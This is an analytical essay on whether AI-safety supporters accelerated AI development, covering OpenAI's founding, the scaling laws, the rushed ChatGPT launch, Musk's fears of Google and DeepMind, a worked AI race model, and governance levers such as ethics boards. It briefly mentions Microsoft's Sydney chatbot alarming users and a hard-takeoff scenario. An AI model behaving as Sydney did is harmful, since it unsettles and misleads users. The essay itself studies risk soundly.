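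The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), wrote that Szilard had tried secrecy before he urged the US to build a bomb. henryaj thought that supporters of AI labs had skipped the secrecy stage, since it was not obvious that anyone else was about to spend millions on training language models, or even wanted to. The scaling laws also made spending hundreds of millions much less risky, because they predicted the gains. henryaj added that a Chinese lab had since released a model nearly as good as one of Anthropic's best at a fraction of the price, and suspected that the effort to stay ahead of China had started the race.

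OpenAI's researchers could also have followed Szilard's first policy and kept the scaling laws unpublished. This would have done little harm to safety, because Amodei's plan needed a capable model to study but did not need rivals to know how to build one. Of the choices supporters made at OpenAI, publishing the scaling laws is the hardest to defend by arguing that AGI was coming anyway.

### The rush to launch ChatGPT

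Reuters reported on the timing of ChatGPT's release in a June 2026 article carried by Daily Sabah. OpenAI's related projects in 2022 included a "super-assistant" and a chat interface that Schulman, one of the founders, was building separately. At one point, OpenAI officials considered launching the assistant in March 2023 with GPT-4, their next large model. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and he told staff to get a competing product ready as fast as they could. One person told Reuters that staff suddenly had to "ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

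GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, so the rush brought the chatbot forward by 104 days, or about three and a half months. The account depends on four unnamed people, and officials had only considered a March release. The speedup could be smaller if Schulman's interface would have come out before March anyway, or larger if the assistant would have been delayed past March.

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, early in 2022 but held it back from the public to do safety research. Semafor has suggested that Claude might have become a sensation if it had come out before ChatGPT. If so, the boom would have come only a few months later without the rush, because Anthropic released Claude publicly within months of ChatGPT.

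The figure of three and a half months is for a product launch, so it does not follow that AGI will arrive that much sooner. OpenAI already had the model behind ChatGPT, and the launch did not make that model more capable. The next, more capable model came out in the month that officials had been considering all along. A launch can bring AGI closer only indirectly, by drawing in money and talent or by changing what rivals do. ChatGPT did all of these, but people disagree widely about how much closer they brought AGI.

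The best-known estimate of how much supporters' actions sped AI up is in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 post by Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI and defends that work in the post. One commenter supposed that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, an increase of 2% to 5%. By the commenter's estimate, this would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, the commenter guessed that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had simply not released ChatGPT.

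The method of estimating how much a launch added to the resources going into AI, then how much faster those resources move the field, is reasonable. The inputs now look low, given how much OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July 2026, because companies invest based on such figures. However, much of this revenue would have come eventually, whenever the first popular chatbot appeared, and only the part that came earlier counts towards acceleration.

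Another commenter argued that a launch N months early brings transformative AI forward by at least N months, because it also brings forward demand, investment and talent. This assumes that everything after the launch happens earlier too. But GPT-4 did not come out any earlier, and new chip factories take years to build regardless of public interest in chatbots. Rivals did respond to the launch: Google's leaders declared an emergency and merged its two AI research groups, and Zuckerberg regretted not having taken part. But they were reacting to ChatGPT's success, and would presumably have reacted the same way if it had come in March.

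A comment in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that removing the safety researchers' contribution to ChatGPT would not have changed much either. The commenter thought someone else would probably have used RLHF, since Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models after GPT-3, and would have built the same thing or something as good. If companies had not adopted RLHF, the commenter argued, it would most likely have been because cruder methods worked just as well.

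Anthropic's continuing presence may have mattered more than the rumour of its chatbot. In 2023 a forum commenter estimated that it had added three to five months of progress towards AGI over the previous nine months. The commenter reasoned that without Anthropic, OpenAI would have faced little competition from Google and could have relied for longer on ChatGPT and then on GPT-4. Instead, OpenAI added features such as the ability to run code, and Anthropic responded with a model that could take in far more text at once. Later Reuters reporting supports the idea that the two companies pushed each other. Amodei moved researchers to "reasoning" models in late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them, and OpenAI put more resources into its coding product after Anthropic's took off in late 2025. But these are mostly changes in which product each company worked on first, and nobody has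 shown how to convert them into months of progress.

| Action removed | What would have come later | Estimated difference | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $20 million of the 2017 grant | OpenAI's work, if nobody replaced the money | Nearly 5 months of spending | Tax filings |
| The same | Nothing; fundraising would have come sooner | None, or a slight slowing | Moskovitz |
| GPT-3 | A model of the same size | About 9 months | Growth in model size, 2019–20 |
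| OpenAI altogether | A product like ChatGPT | At least a few years | A critic's guess |
| The two-week rush | ChatGPT | About 3.5 months | Dates in Reuters' report |
| ChatGPT's release | AGI | 1–4 weeks | A guess from 2023 |
| Anthropic, from late 2022 to mid-2023 | AGI | 3–5 months | A guess from 2023 |

These figures can't be added together, because they overlap and only the last two concern the arrival of AGI. They also suggest that actions earlier in the chain could have changed more. In 2019, a handful of people at one lab were still arguing over whether to build GPT-3. By late 2022, two labs had working chatbots, so stopping one of them would have gained little time.

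### Musk's regret

In July 2026, Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and that Anthropic had then split off from OpenAI and become the leader in the field. He said these steps had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention" (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026).

Musk had reasons to describe OpenAI as a plan that went wrong, since he had lost his lawsuit against it two months earlier and was running a competitor. He gave no estimate of the acceleration, so his statement adds little to the evidence on its size. It is better evidence about his intentions, and it fits what he wrote in 2015 and 2016, when he wanted OpenAI to catch DeepMind and hardly discussed how a second strong lab would affect the pace of the field.

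Musk concluded that "all roads lead to acceleration", that he could see no way to stop it, and that he could either be sad about it or "join the club". He and the other founders had started OpenAI in 2015 because they thought AI was coming anyway. Eleven years later, he cited the speed that OpenAI had helped to create as a reason to keep building. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reported that he nonetheless spoke warmly of Anthropic's people and called Amodei principled. According to Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models*, he also wanted the leading companies to hold regular calls about safety, but the calls would not slow them down.

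### The case for speeding up early

Some people who accept that the labs sped AI up think the world is better off for it. In a forum debate with a critic of Anthropic, one defender argued that somebody would eventually have scaled up language models even if nobody had founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The defender said that none of the leading companies would then have cared about AI risk, and that computers would have been cheaper by that time, so AI would have gone from weak to dangerous faster.

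Grace had considered the same worry about a pause. If the price of computing power halves every two and a half years, the same money buys four times as much after five years. A company that discovered scaling in 2025 instead of 2020 could have skipped several generations of models that were actually released one at a time, with time for people to study each. On this view, GPT-3 did some good by using up the room to scale up quickly early on, while there was little of it.

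The dispute depends on how much more a year of safety preparation is worth once large language models exist. In an invented example, early scaling brings language models in 2020 and AGI in 2030, while without it language models arrive in 2023 and AGI in 2031. Early scaling leaves one year less to prepare but gives researchers ten years with language models instead of eight. If a year with these models is worth k times as much for safety as a year without them, early scaling gives 10k and late scaling gives 3 + 8k, so early scaling is better when k is above 1.5. Amodei, who thinks little of safety research on weak models, would presumably put k well above that for the years just before AGI. Someone who expects the solution to come from theory that does not depend on any particular AI system would put it near 1.

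The defender explained the disagreement in much the same way, saying that people who think safety research needs working systems care most about how long they have with those systems, while people who trust theory care most about the total time. The critic denied that the case against the labs depended on trusting theory, and said that several people with very different outlooks had concluded that safety research could not keep up with companies competing to release ever more capable models.

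The critic's best answer was that the boom after ChatGPT also sped up investment in AI chips, so computing power in 2026 is further along than it would have been. Early scaling used up some of the hardware overhang, then attracted the investment that created a new one. The defender accepted that AI chips had advanced faster but thought that earlier language models still meant a slower final stage. The critic admitted not knowing how to model this. AI's progress since the summer of 2026, with AI helping to build its successors, weakens the defender's case because the final stage has not obviously been slow. It does not refute the case, since a later start might have made that stage faster still.

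Visible progress also made people more aware of AI's dangers. Hinton and Bengio shortened their forecasts in 2023, and few legislators had thought about the dangers before their constituents were using chatbots. If AGI was coming within a decade or two, learning of the dangers a few years earlier was worth something, even if it meant some acceleration. But ChatGPT drew the attention of legislators to the dangers and of investors to the opportunity at the same time, and the investors acted sooner. Companies committed billions within months, whereas the US and China only began a regular dialogue on AI in late 2026.

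Supporters also claim that risk-aware companies behaved better than others would have. Critics reply that RLHF made models safer only in a fairly superficial way, and that any company selling a chatbot would have needed it because customers and regulators would insist. Microsoft, for example, had to rein in its own chatbot in 2023 after the version known as Sydney alarmed users. The supporters' best example is Anthropic's decision to keep Claude from the public for most of 2022, since a company with no worries about risk would have had every reason to launch. However, OpenAI took only two weeks to release ChatGPT in response to a rumour about Claude.

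## The fear that Google would control AGI

Musk wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google, and he now regrets how much it sped up AI. Whether OpenAI was worth that acceleration depends on what its founders feared. They forecast that Google would build AGI first unless somebody challenged it, and they judged that one lab far ahead was worse than several close rivals. They proposed a nonprofit lab that would spread the power of AI widely. Any of these ideas could be right while the others were wrong. Google might have been on course to build AGI first and still have been a safer winner than whichever lab won a race. Or a Google monopoly might have been as dangerous as the founders thought, and OpenAI might have become the next monopoly.

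### Google after it bought DeepMind

By 2015 Google owned DeepMind and Google Brain, two of the strongest AI research groups in the world. PC Gamer's article on the trial exhibits, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, reports that Nadella, who was already running Microsoft, agreed in pre-trial testimony that Google had been by far the dominant player in machine learning. Musk told the jury that Google had all the money, all the computers and all the talent, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. That was an exaggeration, since Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million a year. But nobody involved seems to have doubted that Google was ahead.

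DeepMind's sale also suggested that a small lab would struggle to stay independent. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese essay based on a biography and a documentary about Hassabis, recounts how he gave up nearly half the company for Thiel's first $2.3 million, took $5 million from Musk and raised $25 million in 2013. He grew tired of proving DeepMind's worth to one investor after another. Google offered computing power, a promise of independence and an ethics board.

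Musk testified that OpenAI grew out of a 2015 quarrel with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who was then his friend. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Page predicted AI would bring utopia, Musk thought he was ignoring the risks, and Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and decided it was an "open-source nonprofit."

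This is Musk's account, given 11 years later, when he was a plaintiff who needed the jury to believe that OpenAI began as a charity. Emails from 2015 support part of it. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reports that Musk suggested calling the lab "Freemind" to contrast it with what he saw as DeepMind's "one ring to rule them all" approach. So he did distrust DeepMind at the time, but the emails are not evidence of what Page said to him.

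If Page did say it, the fear was about more than market power, because an owner who is content for machines to replace people has little reason to pay for safety. But Page stopped running Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2019. In 2015, a founder who expected AGI around 2045 had less reason to care about the opinions of Google's boss than one who expected it by 2020.

Musk's friendship with Page ended over OpenAI's hiring of Sutskever. Musk said in his deposition that Page, Hassabis and Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, did everything they could to keep Sutskever, and that Page never spoke to Musk again after Sutskever left. On the morning of OpenAI's launch, before the public announcement, Altman heard that Google's DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team. He asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

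### From "extreme mental stress" to "0%. Not 1%"

On 22 February 2016, Musk told Brockman to spend whatever it took to hire the best people. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote, adding that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He did not mention anything Hassabis had said or done to support that description.

The founders soon had reason to worry about computing power as well. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's AI lab 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600, so by his estimate Google Brain had roughly 170 times as many.

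On 31 January 2018 Karpathy sent Musk a chart of submissions to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had between 20 and 30 each. Musk told his colleagues within the hour that OpenAI was heading for certain failure, and asked Karpathy what he would do. Karpathy's answer, in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, was an argument about capital:

1. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computers, and might now be spending twice that.
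2. Alphabet had earned about $20 billion that year, so it could afford DeepMind even if DeepMind never earned anything.
3. Google could copy any published advance almost at once and run it at a larger scale. A lab that could not compete but kept publishing might therefore be "making things worse" by helping Google for free.
4. OpenAI needed a business that could pay for research on Google's scale. A new product would take too long and distract the researchers.
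5. Tesla could be that business, if OpenAI helped it sell self-driving cars within two or three years.

DeepMind's $250 million was 22 times what OpenAI spent in 2016, so the concern about money was justified. But Karpathy worked for Musk at Tesla, and his proposal would have put OpenAI under Musk's control. Musk forwarded Karpathy's email, adding that Tesla was the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google", and that even then the chance of becoming a counterweight was small. Musk left OpenAI's board less than three weeks later.

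Some of Musk's circle thought about hindering Google directly. On 16 February Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, told him there was a very low probability of a good future "if someone doesn't slow Demis down". She thought Musk could do it, but he doubted that he could "in a meaningful way".

In his final estimate, on 26 December 2018, Musk wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough, because OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". He linked to an article about AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and wrote that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands.

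Musk's 0% estimate assumed no dramatic change in OpenAI's resources, and they did change dramatically when Microsoft invested the next summer. But he overestimated how much money OpenAI needed. GPT-3 came out 17 months after his email and cost perhaps $15 million. Musk and Karpathy were right that AI would eventually cost billions a year, but a lab could become relevant for much less before its rivals started spending heavily.

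Karpathy's worry about copying was also sound, but the copying mostly went the other way, since OpenAI built GPT-3 on Google's transformer.

### Google's place in late 2026

Google is still competing but has not won. *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸* (博阳, 2026) summarised a report by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and AI. The firm considered Google's Gemini 3 Pro the strongest model in the world when it came out in November 2025, and Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI. Google then fell behind. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman, and Jeff Dean and other senior researchers left. *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Sen, 2026) reported that insiders wondered whether Google had lost its way.

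Two days after the reshuffle, SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and that Google's odds of reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero". The quotation comes from The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?*, in which a reporter thought the claim went much too far. She was right, as Google was back at the top 82 days later.

| Date | Google's new model | Standing |
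|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | First, for a few weeks |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | First |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | Third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI |

The 2026 rows come from Artificial Analysis, a testing firm that combines many benchmarks into one index. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's model 53 points, 23 more than its previous large model. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google in the lead. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put Google third three weeks later, although its score had gone up, and the lead had changed twice in a month.

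The founders forecast that Google would win unless somebody challenged it. Because they then challenged it themselves, the 2026 ranking cannot directly refute their forecast. What Google did while it had few challengers is better evidence.

For years Google had the money, the chips, the researchers and the transformer, but it did not put them together. SemiAnalysis blamed a culture that was "extremely bureaucratic, painfully slow, and strategically timid". Google also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, and its cloud business and its Gemini team have competed for the same machines. None of these weaknesses depended on OpenAI, so without a rival, Google would probably have reached today's AI later than the founders feared.

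Without OpenAI, Google would probably still have reached AGI before anyone else. Neither of the two labs ranked above it in November 2026 would exist in its present form, and Meta and the Chinese companies were no quicker than Google to bet on language models. So OpenAI's founders were probably right that Google was ahead but wrong about how fast it was moving. Their lab did create the competition they wanted, but it also sped up the field.

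### How rivals change the risk

OpenAI's founders considered several strong labs safer than one. In *The Verge*'s account of the trial, everybody was afraid of Hassabis throughout. In OpenAI's launch interviews, Musk said there were two schools of thought, many AIs or a small number, and that many was probably good. Altman reasoned that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing would counteract a single dominant AI that went wrong.

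A formal argument for the opposite view was already two years old. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams that can get ahead by skimping on safety. The model works like this:

1. There are n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 1 (full precautions) to 0 (none).
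3. The team with the highest c − s builds AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway. Each team wins one time in n, so that cost is ε/n. Teams keep cutting corners until the gain equals the cost, which gives

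s = µ/(en), and a risk of disaster of 1 − µ/(en)

If µ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A single team has no rivals, so it takes full precautions.

Adding teams can sometimes reduce the danger. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take risks. When skill matters a great deal, a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win. The last column of this table shows such a case.

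| Teams | Nobody knows any capability; µ = 1, e = 1 | The same, with e = 0.5 | Each knows only its own; µ = 5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 1.3% |

By this reasoning, OpenAI made the race riskier by adding a team and by adding enmity, since Musk thought a DeepMind victory would be a catastrophe and Page stopped speaking to him. With two teams and µ = 1, raising enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1 takes the risk from zero to 50%. Publishing research can add to the risk because it lets rivals judge one another. If the two teams at e = 1 know each other's capabilities, the risk rises to 67%.

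The founders could reject the assumption that a lone team is safe. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team wants to avoid disaster and knows which precautions work. The founders doubted that this was true of Google's leaders, and they thought even a safe AGI could be a disaster if one man controlled it. If q is the chance that a lone Google ends in something that bad, then at e = 1 and µ = 1, adding a second team is worthwhile only if q is above 50%. If the two teams get along well enough to lower e to 0.6, the threshold falls to about 17%. This calculation favors the founders, because it ignores the chance that the winner of a two-team race would also abuse its power.

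So the case for a second lab was much stronger if the labs were on good terms, and some of OpenAI's founders understood this. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should make clear it would not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". Three months later OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with a careful project that came close to building AGI first. A team that would keep that promise has an enmity near zero in the model.

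There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put participants in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but its risk built up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. Participants made unsafe choices because of early momentum, their opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as a taste for risk. They risked only their own winnings and were not running companies, so the experiment gives little evidence of how large the effect would be at an AI lab. But fear of falling behind is a fair description of Musk's emails from 2016 to 2018.

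### Alexander's objection and Sutskever's reply

Six days after the launch, Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) attacked the plan to share AI with everyone. The launch interviews had worried about a "Dr. Evil" who uses AI for bad ends, but Alexander focused on a careless "Dr. Amoral" who only wants to finish first. Dr. Good tests his AI for as long as it takes, so Dr. Amoral, who doesn't, wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes his methods, Dr. Amoral can download them and skip the testing, and the most careless person in the world then determines how fast AI is developed.

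Alexander thought openness made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. Then there would be many systems of similar strength, and the main question would be who owned them. But he feared a "hard takeoff", in which an AI could be as clever as a cow in January and prove the Riemann hypothesis by February. In that case, giving everyone an AI would not help, because nobody would be in control for long.

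He also asked what was so bad about a monopoly. He argued that people had feared Microsoft would use Windows to take over the internet, but then Apple and Google overtook it. He added that governments break up companies that grow too powerful. Even if Google secretly built an AI stronger than the US government and took over the world, he thought this would be much less bad than human extinction. This is the most direct challenge to the founders' value judgement, but it assumes that somebody keeps control of the AI. If Page really was content for AI to replace people, a Google victory and human extinction were not separate outcomes.

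Sutskever's answer to Alexander's essay was that OpenAI would share less as it got closer to building AI. That works only if the lab can tell that it is getting close. In a hard takeoff it would get little warning, so the plan was weakest in the case that worried Alexander. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an early critique on LessWrong, argued that a credible close competitor would make DeepMind more dangerous, however dangerous it already was. Sharing less later would not address that problem.

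Not everyone who worried about AI agreed with Alexander. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) described a split within the AI safety community and thought many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI. Events have also favored the founders more than Alexander expected. AI did reach mathematics on the level of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, but it did so over several years, in steps that outsiders could watch, and rival labs have stayed within months of one another. This is close to the slow scenario in which Alexander thought openness made the most sense. That could still change, since AI has been speeding up its own development since the summer.

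OpenAI became less open, as Sutskever had planned, but only partly in time. When it kept the design of GPT-4 secret in 2023, it had already published the scaling laws, the part of its research a Dr. Amoral would most have wanted.

### Google's chatbots before and after ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, Google behaved more like a slow Dr. Good than a Dr. Amoral. In May 2021 it announced LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. When ChatGPT came out 18 months later, Google had chosen not to sell the technology and had let only a limited number of people try a restricted demonstration.

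Safety was probably only one of Google's reasons for holding back. A chatbot that states falsehoods embarrasses a search company more than a startup, and it might draw visitors away from the pages where Google sells advertising. In an interview that The Verge replayed, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said people had adopted these technologies faster than Google expected and that he had to reorganise the company for them. Google seems more likely to have misjudged demand than to have held back on principle. For a comparison between one leading lab and several, its motive matters less than the result, which is that Google was more cautious about release than any of its rivals were under pressure.

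Google took fewer precautions once ChatGPT gave it a close rival, as one would expect from a model of racing. Huxiu describes Google rushing out its own chatbot, Bard, whose botched debut cut the company's market value by more than $100 billion. Google then merged Brain and DeepMind under Hassabis, and by the autumn of 2026 it had released four models in seven weeks.

Google is still somewhat cautious. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reported that the company first offered Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners. But Neon, released seven weeks later, was available to the public from the first day.

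Someone who feared Google in 2015 could answer that a company can be slow to launch a chatbot and still misuse AGI once it has it. Google's dealings with the military support this answer. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Hassabis sold DeepMind on the condition that its technology would not be used for military purposes, and Google has since agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for essentially whatever the government wants, including autonomous weapons. So the founders had reason to doubt that promises made to DeepMind would bind Google.

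Their fear of Hassabis himself now looks less justified, since he never gained sole control over anything like AGI. In August 2026, The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026) reported fresh concern that Google was absorbing DeepMind, whose new head reports to Pichai. Hassabis has also asked the US government to set up a body to oversee companies that build the most advanced models, which a would-be dictator would be unlikely to do. He might have behaved differently with a commanding lead, but the emails gave no reason to expect that.

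### The danger of giving Musk control

By the summer of 2017 the founders had decided that a nonprofit could not raise enough money, and they began to design a for-profit company. Musk wanted to run it. Brockman told Zilis on 4 September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of it.

On 13 September Musk described the board he had in mind. Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would hold three seats and he would appoint four, so that he would "unequivocally have initial control". He expected the board to grow to 12 members and then perhaps 16, and his share of the influence to shrink to about 25%, the least he would be comfortable with.

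Musk's own rules made it doubtful that control would pass from him. The board could add a member only if all but one of the existing members agreed, so any two could block a newcomer. Musk's four appointees could have refused every candidate and kept a four-to-three majority for as long as they liked. He was writing after midnight and called the plan approximate, and he may have sincerely intended to share control, but the rules as written left that choice to him.

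A week later, in an email headed "Honest Thoughts", Sutskever and Brockman told him so. The structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want that, they wrote, but he had also shown during the negotiation that control was extremely important to him. He insisted on being chief executive although he said he hated the job. He had told them that their power to leave would protect them, and they answered that once the company was close to AGI, it would matter more than any individual in it. Then they turned his own argument on him:

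- The purpose of OpenAI was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship".
- Musk was afraid that Hassabis could create one, and so were they.
- It was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

The reasoning is sound even if Musk was not a bad man, and it applies to anyone who ran the company in his place. In the same letter they told Altman they could not fully trust his judgement and did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and they asked how AGI connected to his political goals.

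Their motives were also mixed. In September 2017 Brockman wrote in his private notes that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. Fortune (2026) called the notes the most damaging evidence supporting Musk's claim that his colleagues had deceived him. The notes are a reason to doubt that the letter was motivated only by principle, though Brockman could want money and still be right that one man should not control AGI.

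Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough," and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. OpenAI remained formally a nonprofit for another 18 months, then created a for-profit company with Altman as chief executive.

Musk did not get control of the lab, largely because Sutskever and Brockman wrote that letter. But OpenAI did not spread power as its founders had promised, either. It is now worth $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Musk acknowledged at the trial that his own lab, xAI, is for-profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). A handful of large companies now compete to build AGI. That is better than one if the danger is a monopoly, but it is far from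 the AI "freely available to everyone" that Altman described in 2015.

### What the founders could have known in 2015

The forecast was reasonable because Google was ahead on nearly every measure, and outsiders could not easily have known how slowly it would use its advantages. In February 2016 Sutskever still believed that ideas mattered more than large clusters of computers, so a small lab of excellent researchers looked like a serious competitor.

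The danger of racing was public knowledge. *Racing to the Precipice*, available since 2013, concluded that more teams and more enmity between them usually raise the risk, which is easy to grasp without the mathematics. The founders could have disputed its assumptions, as their defenders still can. But in their 2015 emails, Altman and Musk discussed how to assemble a strong team and hardly mentioned how Google would respond, even after DeepMind had begun to fight for their recruits.

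OpenAI's founders also had good reason to doubt that a nonprofit could cover its costs. DeepMind had sold itself to Google less than two years earlier, partly because raising money was such a burden. On 20 November 2015, three weeks before the launch, Musk told Altman that the structure did not seem optimal and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI adopted roughly that structure in 2019. The founders could not have known how much money they would need, because that depended on the later discovery that models keep improving as they get larger.

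Altman's June 2015 plan for a governing group of five carried the risk of replacing one ruler with another. A group of five would have spread power more than a single ruler, but not widely. Altman did not say who would choose the members' successors or what would happen if they fell out. Nobody could have predicted the details of the 2017 quarrel, but a rule that no single person could ever control the lab would have been easy to adopt in 2015, when there was no company to own. Brockman and Sutskever asked for such a rule in August 2017, after Musk had become the main source of money and had asked for a majority.

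## Money, board seats and charters as means of influence

Supporters who wanted to keep a lab on course used other formal safeguards besides a rule against one-person control. They bought shares and board seats, negotiated an ethics board, and wrote a charter, a cap on profits and a trust. These arrangements are a good test of the belief that concerned people could steer a lab from inside, because each gave somebody a definite power, and for most of them there is some record of what happened when that person tried to use it.

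### DeepMind's investors and its ethics board

Founders Fund, Thiel's venture firm, owned nearly half of DeepMind and had a board seat, held by its partner Luke Nosek. This was the strongest formal position of any early supporter. Thiel knew the case for worrying about AI, since he was a major donor to the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked. But there is little sign that he or his firm used the stake to press DeepMind on safety.

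Musk told CNBC in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not to make money. The investment gave him little influence. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, when Google moved to buy DeepMind, Musk and Nosek tried to raise money for a rival offer, and Musk told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI. Hassabis sold to Google anyway.

Tallinn, who ended up with about 1%, had thought more about what a small investor could do. He reasoned that AI companies would find money somewhere, and that it would be better coming from people who cared about safety and would speak up. He led Anthropic's first round in 2021 for similar reasons. In April 2023 he told Semafor that the approach had not worked, and that founding a safety-focused company like Anthropic also meant proliferation.

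An investor can crowd out careless investors only while a company wants to raise a limited amount of money. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The $124 million round that Tallinn led was less than 0.1% of that. It bought a larger share of the company than later money did, but it could not keep later investors out.

DeepMind's founders asked for more control than any of their investors did. Google agreed to set up an ethics board as a condition of buying the company in 2014. According to a 2019 investigation in *1843*, The Economist's sister magazine, the two companies signed an agreement that gave this board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind created it. This may be the greatest formal power any early supporters obtained over a lab.

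Google did not publish the board's membership or rules. By most accounts the board met only once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's company SpaceX. Four months later Musk launched OpenAI to compete with DeepMind. The board's authority over AGI would have mattered only once AGI existed, which Legg forecast for about 2028. The board therefore had to last 14 years, but it was inactive after less than two years.

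The founders then spent years negotiating for legal independence from Google, The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021. One idea was a structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. DeepMind had little to bargain with, because it had lost £477 million in 2019 and its parent had written off a £1.1 billion debt the same year. Its founders could threaten to leave, but Google would have kept the company.

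### What Open Philanthropy bought

When OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, the foundation responded with a larger proposal. It would give $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more alignment research, deeper analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" this partnership. It expected the money alone to do some good, but that was not why it was giving so much.

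Company figures in Fortune (2024) put Musk's donations to the nonprofit at under $45 million and everyone else's at over $90 million. So Open Philanthropy supplied at most a third of the money that did not come from Musk. The foundation was comfortable with its share because OpenAI had other large sources of revenue, but this also meant that the foundation could not put much pressure on OpenAI by threatening to withdraw its funding.

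Open Philanthropy set itself three questions for judging the partnership:

- Had it led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did, or changed the foundation's own thinking?
- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups?
- How closely did the foundation agree with OpenAI's leaders about AI risk?

OpenAI was clearly a leading group when the three years ended in 2020, since it was about to publish GPT-3. Few other funders had backed a leading group that early.

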